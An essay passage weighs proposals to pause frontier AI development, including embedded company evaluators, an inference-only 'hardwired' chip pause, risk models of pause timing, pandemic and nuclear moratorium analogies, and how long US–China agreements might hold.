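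Compensation can protect people whom a narrow rule hits hard. American relief spending supported millions of households during the pandemic, but it probably also added to the inflation that voters later resented. Helping construction workers and small suppliers through an AI pause would cost governments far less than protecting the shareholders of AI companies, and the spending would be easier to defend.

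A public record of the failures that testers catch would let people judge a pause by more than the absence of disasters. The Malawian villagers in Hartmann's study valued flood preparation much more once they knew that it had limited the damage. For AI, the record could describe each dangerous behaviour that testers found, what it might have led to and whether anyone had fixed it. The officials who ordered the pause would have a reason to exaggerate, so someone else should keep the record.

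Amodei's plan does well on this last point. The independent evaluators he wants inside each company would have access similar to an employee's, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. His plan is also narrow, because the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days restricts only what companies do internally, and customers would hardly notice it. The plan is weaker in letting an agency extend that wait substantially. The law should state what evidence would justify an extension, and the agency should publish the losses each one causes.

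### A ten-year pause built into chips

The October working paper proposes a much stronger measure, a "hardwired pause" that would replace training chips with inference-only ones. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training requires additional operations, which the new chips would restrict. Manufacturers could also set the chips to run only approved models, or even build a single model permanently into the hardware.

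Governments would meanwhile have to register existing training chips, verify that nobody was training with them, and phase them out. Two of the paper's co-authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus why they think this is possible. One Dutch company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, and one German company makes the mirrors those machines need. Cheating would also have to happen on an enormous scale to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. He accepts that the verification tools are still in development.

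The proposal is narrow in the way that matters most to the public, because people could keep using existing models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, adds that chips built for a single model would become a better investment, since models would go out of date more slowly. That would partly compensate chip makers, but it would do less for investors who have paid for the prospect of much better models.

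The restrictions might not stay so narrow. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar ban that would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using today's systems, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. But if someone created a system that was catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters of chips. A pause that began after that point would therefore intrude on many more people than an earlier one.

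The hardwired pause is weaker on how it would end. In the Mint article, its length depends on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. These factors determine how long a pause could hold, not when it would be safe to end it. A government can lift a lockdown overnight, but after ten years without new training chips, companies would need time to rebuild their capacity. That delay would make a sudden sprint less likely, though it would also make a mistaken pause slow to correct. The article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips, which might save some of the research that a complete halt would lose.

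### Too short, too long or ignored by rivals

Critics say that a short pause would achieve little. Lifland's estimates for the wait in Amodei's plan support this. But how much a pause achieves also depends on when it starts and what people do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which existing systems carry some risk in every month of use, and each step to a more capable system adds more. Suppose that researchers learn nothing during a pause of *δ* months, that computing power does not grow, and that the existing system carries a risk of *w* a month. The pause then changes total risk by

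Δ*H* = *δw*

This is always an increase, because the dangerous steps still come afterwards. If computing power keeps growing, the result depends on when the pause starts. In the paper's example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the measure of risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts at month 12.8 leaves total risk unchanged, and a later one increases it. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to how fast a company takes it. If danger rises faster than that, a company that rushes to catch up could cancel out the benefit.

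Knock and colleagues' model of the first English lockdown also supported acting early. But an early AI pause would come when the danger was hardest to see, so it would be the most likely to look unnecessary afterwards.

A long pause might become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that shut its oldest nuclear reactors, and within months it had decided to phase out nuclear power. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them for accidents but rarely for cures that arrive late. But some moratoriums end. Biologists halted certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years.

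COVID-19 restrictions give only partial reassurance that a pause on AI training would be temporary. Most American stay-at-home orders ended quickly, but everyone could feel them and many people demanded an end to them. If a pause is as painless as its supporters expect, there will be less pressure to end it. Companies and investors would still push to end it, but they might do so before it was safe. A pause therefore needs a renewal vote more than a lockdown did.

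The AI Futures Project proposes slowing AI development without stopping it for good. Its researcher Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Some benefits would arrive along the way, but countries would have to cooperate for at least as long as they would under a pause.

The hardest objection is that a country that paused AI alone might gain nothing if another country then built the dangerous system. During the pandemic, by contrast, a strict state could still protect some of its residents while its neighbours stayed open, and New Zealand could close its border. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten worries that China would spend a pause building chip factories and then cheat, leaving the United States with a much smaller lead when it restarted.

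*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how long the United States and China would both have reason to keep a voluntary agreement. In its example, where the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Even 31.8 months is far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, let alone ten years. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that cheap and reliable inspection would matter more than goodwill. Inference-only chips might help if they made cheating easier to detect.

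A single country could still do something useful before others act. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that an agreement does not need every country to join if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Both arguments are more convincing for the next year or two than for a decade, because a country that could not buy chips would have a strong reason to learn to make its own.
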